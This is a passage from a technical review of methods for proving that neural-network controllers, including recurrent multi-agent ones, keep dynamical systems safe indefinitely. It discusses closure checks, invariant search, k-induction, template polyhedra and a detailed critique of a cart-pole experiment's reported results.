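Z3 alone timed out on every network larger than 2 × 56, and it also timed out on the 2 × 56 network in the non-deterministic version. The bridge method never took more than about five seconds. Its running time depends mainly on the number of cuts, which does not always increase with network size. For example, the deterministic 2 × 1024 network needed fewer cuts than the 2 × 512 one.

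In the deterministic version, the rectangle is not closed for the 2 × 128 network, and the algorithm found a group of states that proves it. This doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. In an appendix, Zhou and Tripakis report 50-step reachability checks of the deterministic controllers with two other tools, NNV and JuliaReach. NNV failed to prove safety for the 2 × 40 and 2 × 512 networks, and JuliaReach failed for 2 × 512 and 2 × 1024, because the tools' over-approximations were too loose. Neither tool failed for the 2 × 128 network, so that network keeps the object safe for at least 50 steps, and a different invariant might prove that it always does.

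The non-deterministic version is a weaker test of uncertainty than it seems, because the noise can only shorten a move. Every possible successor lies on the straight segment between the present position and the successor for c = 1. A rectangle that contains both ends of a segment contains the whole segment, so for any given network, the noisy system stays in the rectangle exactly when the noiseless one does. Wind that could push the object sideways would be a harder test.

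The comparison also uses a weak baseline, the general-purpose solver Z3. The study did not test a mixed-integer program with propagated bounds, which would suit the maze's linear dynamics. The results show that the bridge method is fast for one agent without memory in two dimensions, but not that checking the whole formula at once is impractical.

### Bounding the whole loop

Zhou and Tripakis tried to use specialised network verifiers for the whole closure check, but the tools they tested could not add a network's input to its output, as x′ = x + 0.1a requires. They also saw no good way to represent a non-deterministic environment in a network, because a network is normally a deterministic function.

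Newer tools remove both obstacles. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to write the networks and environment as a single chain of elementary operations, which may include products, sines and cosines. The disturbance w is an input alongside the state x, with its own range, so the function is deterministic. Linear bound propagation then works backwards from the final condition to x and w, which keeps the states and actions linked. Because the method bounds sines and cosines directly, the proof applies to the original dynamics rather than a piecewise-linear approximation.

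For [−2, 2] in example A, the linear bounds a₁ ≥ x and a₂ ≤ 1 − 0.5x give

x′ ≤ x − 0.5x + 0.5(1 − 0.5x) + w = 0.25x + 0.5 + w.

This is at most 2, and the lower limit follows in the same way. So on paper, a single pass over the whole interval proves what the bridge method cannot prove with any number of pieces. In practice, the lack of slack is still a problem, because the verifier accepts only strict inequalities such as x′ < 2. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes a similar difficulty with certificates whose value must fall at every step. The required fall is almost zero near the target state, so the bounds must be tighter there, and the paper modifies the verifier to favour cuts at that state.

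Like CLIPPER, the verifier splits the region into pieces if the bounds are too loose. It can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies similar bounds to neural certificates in continuous time, where the condition also involves the network's gradient. This approach could check larger networks than methods based on general logic solvers.

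How a tool cuts pieces matters more as the number of variables grows. Zhou and Tripakis's program halves a piece along every dimension at once, which gives four new pieces in the maze. With 4 environment variables and 32 memory units, one cut would produce 2³⁶ pieces, or about 69 billion. Li and colleagues cut along one dimension at a time. They multiply the size of each variable's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of its range, and cut along the variable with the largest result. This avoids creating so many pieces at once, but proving closure for a recurrent agent may still take very many cuts, because the region the pieces have to cover includes the memory units.

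## Finding an invariant

The closure checks described so far start from a candidate set, which a person supplied in most of the examples. Many methods can find a candidate automatically for particular kinds of system, but no algorithm can do so for every system.

### No algorithm can decide every always-property

Hosseini and colleagues prove this limit for their systems using the halting problem. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will eventually stop. Earlier work had shown that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine.

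The system in the proof has one agent, which sees the whole state x. Its action a has as many numbers as x, and the environment copies it into the next state, so x′ = a. Hosseini and colleagues cite a theorem that no algorithm can decide ◇(a₁ > c) for all such networks, where a₁ is the first number in the action and c is a constant between 0 and 1. In outline, the network carries out a computation in its memory and raises a₁ above c only if the computation stops. An algorithm that could decide the formula would therefore solve the halting problem.

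This result concerns "eventually", but it carries over to "always". If the system has a single initial state, it has exactly one path, because nothing in it is uncertain. On that path, a₁ either exceeds c at some step or never does. So ◇(a₁ > c) is false exactly when □(a₁ ≤ c) is true, and an algorithm for always-properties would also decide the formula with "eventually". (Specifications concern x and not a, but here each action becomes the next x.)

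False always-properties are easier to settle, because bounded checks of increasing depth will eventually find any violation. No algorithm can confirm every true one. Since every true always-property has an invariant, any method for finding invariants must sometimes fail to find one, either by running forever or by returning "unknown".

The proof relies on numbers with unlimited digits. If a system ran entirely on a computer that stores each number in 32 bits, it would have finitely many states, and exhaustive search could in principle determine whether any given property always holds.

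### Agents without memory

The agent in this proof has a memory, but Akintunde and colleagues had already given a proof for agents without one in their 2021 journal article. They store everything about a Turing machine in the environment's state: its internal state, the symbol under its head, and two decimal numbers for the tape to the left and right of the head. The tape symbols are 0, 1 and 2, so 0.21 on the right means a 2, then a 1, then blanks.

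To move the head to the right, the system multiplies 0.21 by 10. The integer part of 2.1 is the new symbol under the head, and 0.1 remains as the tape on the right. To put the symbol that the head leaves behind onto the left-hand tape, the system adds it to the left-hand number and divides the sum by 10. In one version of the proof, the environment computes these updates and the agent always outputs the same action. In another, the agent's network computes them and the environment copies the result.

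Akintunde and colleagues compute the integer part with a small ReLU network. Hosseini and colleagues object that this is impossible, because the integer part jumps from 1 to 2 when x reaches 2, whereas the output of a ReLU network changes continuously. They are right that no such network gives the integer part of every number between 0 and 3. But the proof needs it only for numbers that can occur. Since every digit on the tape is 0, 1 or 2, ten times a tape value is never more than 2/9 above a whole number. For all these values, the continuous function

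2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 4)) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 1))

equals the integer part exactly. At x = 1.5 it gives 1.5 instead of 1, but 1.5 would require a digit 5 on the tape. The network that Akintunde and colleagues describe appears to have this form. The machine's other case distinctions depend only on whole numbers, so continuous functions can handle them too, and the theorem survives the objection.

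This trick is unnecessary when the environment carries out the computation. Hosseini and colleagues allow the environment to be described by any finite combination of linear inequalities, which can include jumps such as "if 1 ≤ x < 2, then y = 1". Always-properties are therefore undecidable even for one agent without memory in a deterministic environment, because the environment's state can serve as the memory.

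A time limit makes the problem decidable. Hosseini and colleagues rewrite each bounded formula as a combination of linear conditions at fixed steps. Describing the states after t steps takes at most t + 1 times as many variables as describing the system, so a solver faces a finite problem, though it can be very hard. Akintunde and colleagues study bounded formulas of a related logic that can also express "on some path", and prove that checking them is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

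### Algorithm 4: searching from both ends

Hosseini and colleagues look for invariants with their Algorithm 4, which takes a system, a condition φ and a maximum depth k. It starts from I₀, the set of initial joint states, and M₀, the set of all joint states. For t = 1, 2, …, k it does the following:

1. Compute Iₜ = e(Iₜ₋₁) and Mₜ = e(Mₜ₋₁).
2. If some state in Iₜ violates φ, return "False".
3. If every state in Mₜ₋₁ satisfies φ, return "True".
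4. If Iₜ lies inside the union of I₀, …, Iₜ₋₁, return "True".

If there is no answer by depth k, it returns "Unknown".

A forward search computes the sets Iₜ, where Iₜ contains the states that the system can be in after exactly t steps. When a new set adds no states to the earlier ones, their union is closed, meaning that no transition leaves it. This union is the reachable set, which is the smallest invariant.

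Mₜ contains the states that the system could be in after t steps if it could start anywhere. M₀ is the whole space, so M₁ lies inside it. Applying e to both sets shows that M₂ lies inside M₁, and so on, so each Mₜ is closed. But Mₜ may leave out some initial states, so the invariant is the union of Mₜ₋₁ with I₀, …, Iₜ₋₁.

On example A, where x′ = 0.5x + w, the forward search never ends, because the intervals Iₜ keep growing towards radius 2. With backing off and a state space of [−10, 10], the sets Mₜ have radius 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, so M₃ proves |x| ≤ 3. But the radius after t steps is 2 + 8/2ᵗ, always more than 2, so Algorithm 4 returns "Unknown" for |x| ≤ 2 at every depth, even though [−2, 2] passes a single closure check. If the state space is the whole real line, the sets Mₜ don't shrink at all, and even |x| ≤ 3 remains unproved.

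The test in step 4 is also hard for a solver. A state belongs to Iₜ if some run of t steps leads to it. To show that Iₜ is not inside the union, the solver has to find such a state and show that no shorter run leads there. A mixed-integer program can search for a single run, but the encoding for bounded checks cannot directly express a condition on all shorter runs.

### A missing test

The printed loop tests φ on I₁, I₂ and so on, but never on I₀. Suppose the initial states are 0 and 5, every state moves to 0, and φ is x ≤ 1. Then I₁ = {0}, which satisfies φ. M₀ contains 5, so step 3 gives no answer. In step 4, I₁ lies inside I₀ = {0, 5}, so the algorithm returns "True", even though the path that starts at 5 violates φ immediately.

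The fix is to check before the loop that every initial state satisfies φ, and to return "False" if one does not. A result of "True" is then always correct. If step 4 returns it, the algorithm has tested every set in the union. If step 3 returns it, the algorithm has tested the states of the first few steps one set at a time, and all later states lie in Mₜ₋₁.

### Discarding states instead

The invariant that comes from Mₜ₋₁ is not always the largest one that proves φ, although Hosseini and colleagues call it "maximal". For the property |x| ≤ 2.9 in example A, the algorithm finds [−2.5, 2.5], but the larger interval [−2.9, 2.9] is also closed.

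To look for the largest invariant, we can start with all the states that satisfy φ and repeatedly discard those with a successor outside the current set. For |x| ≤ 2 in example A, there is nothing to discard, and the search ends at once. In example B, where x′ = 0.5x + h + w and h′ = 0.5h, we start with |x| ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ h ≤ 10. Three rounds add three conditions:

- 0.5x + h ≤ 2
- 0.25x + h ≤ 1.5
- 0.125x + 0.75h ≤ 1.25

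The top condition guarantees that x is at most 3 after the next step, and each of the others guarantees that the condition above it holds after that step. A fourth round discards nothing, so the set is closed. It contains every initial state and therefore proves |x| ≤ 3. The search found a limit on the memory h without anyone suggesting one. At x = 0, for example, the set allows h up to 1.5.

If a round discards an initial state, the property is false, because the search discards a state only if some path from it leads to a violation. But this search may also run forever. Suppose x starts at 0 and doubles at every step, and φ is |x| ≤ 1. The remaining intervals have radii 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the search never reaches the closed set {0}. With neural networks, the remaining set can also become very complicated, since each round may cut it along the boundaries of all the network's linear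 pieces.

### Why coarser sets can help

The forward search on example A stops if we round each radius up to the next multiple of 0.5. The radius then grows from 1 to 1.5 to 2 and stays there, because an interval of radius 2 has an image of radius 2. This proves |x| ≤ 2, which neither half of Algorithm 4 can do.

Rounding helps here because there are only finitely many multiples of 0.5 between 1 and 10, so a growing radius must eventually stop growing or leave the range. But rounding also adds states that the system may never reach, which can make proofs harder, so the grid has to suit the system. With multiples of 0.3, the radius is 1, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.1 again, which proves |x| ≤ 2.1 but does not settle whether |x| ≤ 2.

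In computer science, "abstract interpretation" means analysing a system with deliberately simplified sets like these. Whether the analysis succeeds often depends on how the sets are simplified.

### Template polyhedra

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) applied this idea to neural controllers. It presented the first method to prove that a neural network keeps a dynamical system safe indefinitely. It covers systems with one agent, a feed-forward network that chooses from a finite list of actions. A disturbance from a given set may affect the next state, the agent's observation or both.

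The procedure resembles the forward half of Algorithm 4, which came four years later, but it uses over-approximations. Starting from the initial states X₀, it computes sets X₁, X₂, …, each containing all successors of the states in the previous set. If some Xₜ adds no states to the earlier sets, the system can never leave their union. If that union contains no bad state, the system is safe forever; otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the over-approximation may include bad states that the system cannot reach. The search may also never end.

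Each Xₜ is a union of template polyhedra. A template is a list of linear expressions, called directions, such as x, −x or x − y. A template polyhedron sets one upper limit for each direction:

- The directions x and −x for every variable give boxes.
- Adding the sums and differences of all pairs of variables gives octagons.
- A template can also leave a variable out, and then the polyhedron puts no limit on it.

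To compute Xₜ₊₁, the method goes through every combination of a polyhedron in Xₜ, an action and a case in the environment's description. For each combination, a mixed-integer program finds the highest value the state can reach along each direction after one step, given that the network chooses that action. The program encodes both the network and the environment, so it preserves the link between states and actions. Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler method that first computes the range of observations for which the network might choose each action and then uses only these ranges, but it failed for every agent.

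For functions such as sines and cosines, the method divides the inputs into small boxes and uses interval arithmetic to bound the output for each box. These bounds contain the function's true values, so the proof applies to the original dynamics.

### The cruise-control example

The importance of the template is clearest in an example with two cars. The car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent in the car behind decides whether to accelerate or brake by 1 metre per second squared. It observes the distance between the cars and its own speed, and the two cars must never collide. Bacci and colleagues analysed one trained network with three templates:

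- Boxes limit the position of each car separately. They lose track of the distance between the cars and soon include collisions.
- Octagons also limit the difference between the positions, so they rule out collisions. But both cars keep moving forward, so each step adds new positions and the search never ends.
- A custom template limits the distance, the difference in speed, the speed of the car in front and the acceleration of the car behind. It puts no limit on the positions themselves, and the search ends with a safe closed set.

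The custom template works because the cars' absolute position on the road doesn't affect safety. A single polyhedron covers the same traffic situation at every point along the road. An exact forward search would never end either, because the cars reach new positions at every step.

### Results on three benchmarks

The experiments covered three problems. In the first, the agent has to keep a ball bouncing by occasionally hitting it downwards, because the ball loses a tenth of its speed at each bounce. The second is cruise control, with and without an error of up to 0.05 in each observation. The third is the cart-pole problem, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep its pole within 12 degrees of upright. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, or 32 for the ball problem. Each proof had a time limit of 300 seconds. The averages in the table include only successful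 proofs.

| Problem | Template | Agents proved safe | Steps until the set closed | Polyhedra in the set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact observations | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, observation errors | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
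| Cart-pole, time step 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

Boxes and octagons over all the variables failed for every cart-pole agent. The custom template is an octagon over just the pole's angle and angular velocity. The proofs therefore hold wherever the cart is, but they don't show that it stays on a track of any given length.

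The method proved five cruise-control agents safe when there are observation errors and left the other 17 undecided. It cannot show that an agent is unsafe, so the results don't support Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a small fraction of the agents remain safe.

The starting conditions printed for cruise control also include cases where no agent could avoid a collision. The gap between the cars can be as small as 30 metres while the car behind is travelling at 36 metres per second, 8 faster than the car in front. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes 8 seconds to remove the difference in speed, and the gap shrinks by 32 metres in that time, so either one of the printed values or the proofs must be wrong.

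A person designed the custom templates, but the same template worked for several agents on the same problem. Templates simplify the shape of a set but don't round its size. On example A, where every image is already an interval, the method would therefore run forever unless it also rounded the interval's limits.

### k-induction

Another way to prove a property is to keep φ as the candidate but use more than one step of history. This is k-induction, which has two conditions:

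- Base: on every path, the first k states satisfy φ.
- Step: whenever k consecutive states of a run satisfy φ, so does every possible next state.

The run in the step condition may start in any joint state, even an unreachable one. The two conditions prove □φ because the base condition covers the first k states of a path, and the step condition then covers each later state in turn. For k = 1, this is the ordinary rule with φ itself as the invariant.

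In example B, the property |x| ≤ 3 fails the step condition for k = 1, because x = 3 and h = 10 lead to a violation. It still fails for k = 4. If x starts at −3 and h at 5, the disturbances −1, −1, 0.375 and 1 give x the values

−3, 2.5, 2.75, 3 and 3.125,

so four states satisfy the property and the next one violates it.

The step condition holds for k = 5. The x after the starting state is at least −1.5 + h − 1, so it can be 3 or less only if h starts at 5.5 or less. By the fifth state, h has halved four times and is below 0.35. The next x is then at most 1.5 + 0.35 + 1 = 2.85, and at least −2.5 because h is never negative. The base condition also holds, since the highest possible values of x in the first five states are 1, 2, 2.25, 2.25 and 2.1875.

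This proof needs no explicit limit on the memory, because a long enough run of safe states rules out the large values of h. However, the solver has to handle five steps at once, with five copies of every network. If we add the condition 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.5, one step is enough.

Some true properties can't be proved with any k. Suppose the memory in example B starts at 0 and never changes, so h′ = h. Then x behaves as in example A, so |x| ≤ 3 is true. But the step condition also covers runs with h = 1. On such a run, x can stay at 3 for any number of steps while w is 0.5, then rise to 3.5 when w is 1. The solver therefore finds a counterexample for every k. In a finite system, we can solve this problem by requiring the k states to be different. This doesn't help with real numbers, because x can change slightly at each step and never repeat a value.

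A case study from network control uses k-induction, but Hosseini and colleagues did not. They suggest IC3 as the most notable method still to be adapted for their systems. IC3 builds an invariant from many small conditions, each excluding a group of states that could lead to a violation.

### Learning the shape of the set

Recent methods try to avoid hand-made templates. Song and colleagues consider a certification authority that receives a finished controller and may not change it. Their verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, needs the set of starting states to be a box, but a system with a neural controller rarely has a box that it never leaves once inside. They therefore train a second network to transform the state space so that such a box exists.

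This second network is an invertible map T that gives each state x new coordinates z = T(x). The candidate is always the cube in which every coordinate of z lies between −1 and 1, so training changes T rather than the cube. In each round, the program takes points from the inside and surface of the cube, along with points that a search has found especially likely to leave it. It follows each point for three steps and penalises T if the point goes beyond a slightly smaller cube. After training, alpha-beta-CROWN checks whether the system, written in the new coordinates, maps the cube into itself. If it does, the states x that correspond to the cube form a closed set, usually with curved sides. Poor training can make this check fail, but it can't make the check accept a set that isn't closed.

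The tests covered 45 controllers:

| System | State variables | Controllers | Closed sets found | Volume relative to the experts' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 20 | 52% to 73% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 | 20 | 4% to 150% |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.016% to 0.025% |

A comparison method found no closed set for any of the 45 systems and was slower on 40 of them. But it is a weak baseline, because it normally trains the controller and the set together, and Song and colleagues had to freeze the controller to make the comparison possible.

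The volumes show how quickly the problem gets harder with more variables. Along each variable, the aircraft's sets extended over 16% to 135% of the preferred range, but they filled only a tiny part of the six-dimensional box, and flights that start elsewhere in the box have no guarantee. Training does not use a list of unsafe states, so the user has to check afterwards that the set avoids them.

These systems have no disturbance or memory. In principle, the method could treat an agent's memory units as additional state variables. An agent with 32 memory units would then have at least 33 variables, far more than the six in the largest test.

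### Training the controller to fit the set

The problem is easier if the designer can still change the controller. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, choose the set in advance and train the network to keep the system inside it. Their systems run in continuous time and may have bounded disturbances, so closure means that the system never moves outwards from the set's boundary, whatever the disturbance.

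They explain why boxes are not enough with an object that has position p and velocity v, where the controller sets the acceleration. In the box |p| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 1, the corner p = v = 1 always causes trouble. The object is at the limit and still moving outwards, and no acceleration can change its velocity instantly. We can cut off this corner and the opposite one by adding the condition |p + v| ≤ 1. With the acceleration −2p − 3v, the new set is closed:

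- Where p = 1, the new condition makes v zero or negative, so p does not rise.
- Where v = 1, p lies between −1 and 0, so the acceleration is at most −1 and v falls.
- Where p + v = 1, the sum changes at the rate v − 2p − 3v = −2, so it falls.

The opposite sides work in the same way. As in the cruise-control example, the shape succeeds because it includes a combination of variables that matters for safety.

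Harapanahalli and Coogan check such sets quickly by treating each combination as an additional variable. The set then becomes a box in a larger space, and they bound the motion on each of its faces with interval arithmetic and linear bounds on the network. The set is closed if all these bounds have the right sign. This test is simple enough to include in training, where a penalty pushes any bound with the wrong sign toward the right one, and the program can check for a complete proof after each round. The approach worked for systems with more than 50 state variables and was faster than methods that test many sample points on the surface of the set. But it produces a new controller, so it cannot certify an existing one.

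### Which states any controller could keep safe

It would help to know whether an invariant can exist before searching for one. In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) study sets in which every state has at least one control input that keeps the system inside the set. The largest such set within the permitted region contains all the states from which some controller could keep the system in the region forever. They do not fix a controller, and the neural network is part of a deterministic environment, where it corrects a physical model.

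Their algorithm discards states in the manner described above, but it works with boxes:

1. Start with the whole permitted region as a single box.
2. For each box, look for one control input that sends every state in the box into the current set.
3. Keep the box if there is such an input. If not, cut the box in half and try again with each half, and discard pieces that fail when they are smaller than a chosen size.
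4. Repeat from step 2 with the boxes that remain, until a round changes nothing.

Step 2 has infinitely many possible control inputs, but the algorithm needs to test only finitely many. It bounds the next state by a box whose sides move linearly as the input changes. Whether this box fits inside the current set can change only when one of its sides crosses the edge of another box. These crossings divide the inputs into regions, so one test per region is enough.

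Unlike an exact search, this algorithm always stops, because there are only finitely many boxes above the minimum size. Rounding in example A guarantees an end in the same way, by limiting precision. The algorithm returns either a correct controlled invariant set or an empty set, which means only that the search found nothing at this precision. The number of boxes can be enormous. If the algorithm cuts each variable's range into about a thousand parts, two variables give about a million boxes and six give about a billion billion.

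A companion algorithm finds states that no controller can keep in the permitted region. It marks a box if every control input leads out of the region or into boxes already marked. If an initial state lies in a marked box, no agent has an invariant that contains that state and stays within the region. In the cruise-control problem, for example, no controller can keep the system in the permitted region if it starts with a 30-metre gap and a speed difference of 8 metres per second.

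## An experiment with recurrent agents: keeping a pole balanced

Hosseini and colleagues tested their Algorithm 4, which searches for invariants from both ends, only on the cart-pole problem, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They used the Cart Pole version from Gymnasium, a library of standard environments for training agents.

The state consists of the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. In the standard version, which Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents, the agent observes all four. Hosseini and colleagues' agents observe only x and θ, so they need memory to work out which way the pole is moving and how fast.

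The property is

□(θ ≤ ε and |x| ≤ 1),

where ε is π/40, π/30, π/20 or π/10 radians, which is 4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees. The cart starts at the centre of the track with the pole upright. In Gymnasium, an attempt ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre. The property is therefore stricter than usual about the cart, but its loosest angle is more lenient than usual.

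Hosseini and colleagues trained three networks: one with a recurrent layer of 16 units, one with a recurrent layer of 32, and one with two recurrent layers of 16. In each, a final linear layer scores each of the two pushes. They used recurrent Q-learning, in which the network learns to estimate the long-term reward of each action and the agent takes the action with the higher estimate.

For each network and each ε, the program tried bound propagation first and then mixed-integer programming, with a maximum depth of 9 and a time limit of 10,000 seconds. It ran on a workstation with a 16-core processor, 256 GB of memory and an RTX 4090 graphics card. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases.

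### The results

In the table, "forward" means the search found an invariant by collecting the states reachable from the start, and "whole space" means it found one by starting from the set of all joint states.

| Network | ε = π/40 (4.5°) | ε = π/30 (6°) | ε = π/20 (9°) | ε = π/10 (18°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 | false, depth 2, 2.7 s | false, depth 1, 2.3 s | false, depth 1, 2.0 s | false, depth 1, 2.3 s |
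| One layer of 32 | proved (forward), depth 3, 41.3 s | timeout, depth 9 | no invariant, depth 8, 7,571.2 s | timeout, depth 9 |
| Two layers of 16 | proved (whole space), depth 1, 9.8 s | proved (whole space), depth 1, 5.3 s | proved (whole space), depth 1, 9.3 s | proved (forward), depth 2, 11.7 s |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the two-layer network keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, that the 16-unit network violates every version of the property, and that the 32-unit network is harder to verify.

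Search depth matters more than network size, which does not explain the difference in difficulty. The 32-unit network and the two-layer network both have 32 recurrent units, so each needs up to 32 binary variables per step for its recurrent layers. By depth 9, these layers alone can require 288 binary variables.

### Comparing the four bounds

A pole that never tilts beyond 4.5 degrees never tilts beyond 6, 9 or 18 degrees either, so the proof for the 32-unit network at π/40 (4.5 degrees) also covers the other three cases in its row.

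The program should also have found these proofs itself. The forward search computes the same sets of states whatever ε is, and at π/40 it found at depth 3 that they had stopped growing, so at a looser bound it should have stopped by depth 3. But the two timeouts are at depth 9, which means that the search passed depth 3 without detecting that the set was closed. A mixed-integer solver's running time can vary unpredictably, which could explain a timeout at depth 3 but not a search that continued past it.

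The entry for π/20 is even stranger, because no possible answer fits it. If the answer was "True", the table should name the kind of invariant, as it does for every other proof. "Unknown" is possible only after depth 9. "False" would contradict both the proof at π/40 and the forward invariant, which implies that every reachable state occurs by step 2, so no violation can first appear at step 8. For the same reason, a mistake in the order of the columns would not explain the entry.

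The other rows have smaller problems of the same kind. The 16-unit network violates the 6-degree version after one step, and any state that violates that version also violates the 4.5-degree one, yet the search took two steps to refute the 4.5-degree version. For the two-layer network, the invariant from the whole space at π/40 would also prove the property at π/10, at the same depth, but the table reports a forward invariant at depth 2.

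### Comparing the results with the motion of the cart

Hosseini and colleagues do not print the equations they used for the cart, but the standard ones are simple enough to check the table against. As algorithmsbooks' *Cart-Pole* sets out, each step updates the position and the angle with the old velocities:

x′ = x + vΔt and θ′ = θ + ωΔt.

The push changes v and ω, so it affects x and θ only one step later. The Gymnasium code, as adapted for continuous actions by jeremybk21 (2023), uses a time step Δt of 0.02 seconds, a force of 10 newtons, a 1-kilogram cart and a 0.1-kilogram pole.

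With these equations, the position and angle after one step do not depend on the agent, so all three networks should pass or fail together at depth 1. But in the table, the 16-unit network fails at depth 1 for three of the bounds, while the two-layer network satisfies all four versions at every time step.

A violation after one step is also physically implausible. If the cart and pole start at rest, neither x nor θ changes in the first step. Even an agent that always pushes in the same direction needs six steps to tilt the pole beyond 4.5 degrees and eleven to tilt it beyond 18. Gymnasium's random starting values make little difference. They are at most 0.05 for each variable, so the angle after one step is at most 0.051 radians, or 2.9 degrees.

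The proofs from the whole space raise a more serious difficulty. The stated ranges are −4.8 to 4.8 for position and −24 to 24 degrees for angle. At depth 1, Algorithm 4 as printed tests whether every state in the whole space satisfies the property, which is false for a cart at 4.8. The test would also fail if the program instead checked the states that remain possible after one step. That step would have to bring every cart to |x| ≤ 1, but a cart at rest at 4.8 is still there one step later. A constant push would need about 44 steps to move it to 1, and the pole would fall long before that.

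The older method of Hosseini and Lomuscio, which checks whether the property's own set is closed, would not work either. A cart at x = 1 that is moving outwards goes beyond 1 at the next step, whatever the agent does. Any invariant for this problem has to limit the velocity near the edge, and the condition |x| ≤ 1 does not limit it.

The forward proofs do not fit the standard equations either. If the cart and pole start at rest and the memory starts at a fixed value, there is only one path, and the forward search can succeed only if this path returns to an earlier joint state. The cart is at 0 at steps 0 and 1 but about 4 millimetres away at step 2, so the state at step 2 is new and a proof at depth 2 is impossible.

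A proof at depth 3 would require the state at step 3 to equal an earlier one. To return to 0, the cart would have to reverse its velocity completely with one push, but one push can only stop it. To repeat the state at step 2, the cart would have to keep the same velocity despite being pushed. The 32-unit network's proof at π/40 is therefore impossible under these assumptions too.

A different time step or update rule could explain some of these results. If the program updated the velocities before the positions, for instance, the first push would affect the angle immediately. But the time step would still have to be about 0.15 seconds, more than seven times the standard one, for that push to tilt the pole beyond 18 degrees. This change also would not explain how a stationary cart gets from 4.8 to 1 in one step.

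### The starting angle and the missing lower limit

Hosseini and colleagues give the upright starting angle as θ = π/2 (90 degrees), which lies outside their range of −24 to 24. They may have measured this one value from the horizontal. In Gymnasium the upright angle is 0, and the program must have used a similar value, because a start at 90 degrees would violate all four bounds and make every network fail at depth 1.

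The condition θ ≤ ε also limits the tilt in only one direction. A controller could let the pole fall the other way, keep the cart near the centre and still satisfy the formula. The condition is probably a misprint for |θ| ≤ ε, since the property for the landing craft in the same paper limits the absolute value of the tilt. But if the program used the formula as printed, even a correct proof would not show that the pole stays up.

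The paper explains none of these points. The front page of the public code repository, mehini's *Vern*, describes the tool's purpose but not the experiments. The verdicts may still be right for the model the program used, but a reader cannot reconstruct that model from the paper.

### Uncertainty and approximation

The experiment does not test uncertain environments, because the standard Cart Pole equations give exactly one next state once the agent has chosen a push. Hosseini and colleagues mention non-determinism only for the landing craft in wind. For Cart Pole, they also fix the starting position and angle and mention no range of starting velocities.

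This makes the problem much easier than the method requires. If the only path returns to an earlier joint state within three steps, simulating three steps is enough to show it. An invariant is more useful when it has to cover many paths at once, for example when an unknown gust pushes the cart at every step or the pole can start at any angle within a range.

Uncertainty would also be a natural way to handle the approximation of the dynamics. Hosseini and colleagues proved their results for a piecewise-linear cart and pole. They note that such approximations can be as precise as desired, but do not give the number of pieces or the size of the error for this experiment.

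A small error can matter a great deal over unlimited time. For example, a system that starts at x = 1 and follows x′ = 1.001x exceeds 2 after 694 steps. If we approximate it by x′ = x, the error is only 0.1% per step, but we can then prove that x never exceeds 2, which is false for the true system. An upright pole is similarly sensitive, because a small deviation soon starts doubling about every nine steps if nothing corrects it.

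To get a guarantee for the true equations, we can add the error to the model as a disturbance. The crudest approximation replaces sin θ by θ, which is wrong by at most 0.012 for angles up to 24 degrees. With the standard constants, this changes ω by at most about 0.004 radians per second in one step, whereas a push changes it by about 0.29. We would let the environment add any number between −0.004 and 0.004 to ω at each step, and widen this range to cover the errors in the other terms. The true next state would then always be among the model's possible next states, so a closed set for the enlarged model would also be closed for the true system. Such a proof would need an invariant with some slack, and a path that returns to an earlier state would no longer be enough.

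### How much three networks can show

Taken at face value, the experiment shows that the program can prove an always-property for a recurrent agent from start to finish, since one correct proof is enough to show this. Hosseini and colleagues present their unbounded results as the first of their kind. The experiment also suggests that running times can differ by a factor of hundreds between networks with the same number of units.

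The experiment cannot show how often the method succeeds. The table's twelve entries are not independent tests because the four bounds are nested. Each row concerns one number, the largest angle that the pole reaches under that network. Reporting the smallest ε for which a proof succeeds would be more useful to an engineer than reporting results for four fixed values.

The experiment also cannot show that two layers are better than one, because there is only one trained network of each shape, and training the same shape again from different random weights can produce a different controller. The 16-unit network may have been a poor controller, and the paper gives no simulation scores to rule this out. Training ten networks of each shape and reporting their scores would make it possible to separate the effect of shape from luck in training.

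Cart Pole is also a small problem, with four state variables and a single agent. The paper's experiment with several agents covers only properties with a time limit. In an interview that the research group SAIL (2023) published about the earlier algorithm, Hosseini named a moon rover as a typical vehicle that has to remember past observations, and said that verification did not yet scale to systems that complex.

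## What several agents add

Cart Pole has only one agent. The three conditions on an invariant are the same with several agents, because Hosseini and colleagues include every agent's memory in the joint state from the start. The inductive proof uses only the transition map e, which can contain any number of networks.

The sets do become much larger. If the environment's state has m numbers and agent i's memory has nᵢ, a joint state has

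m + n₁ + … + nₛ

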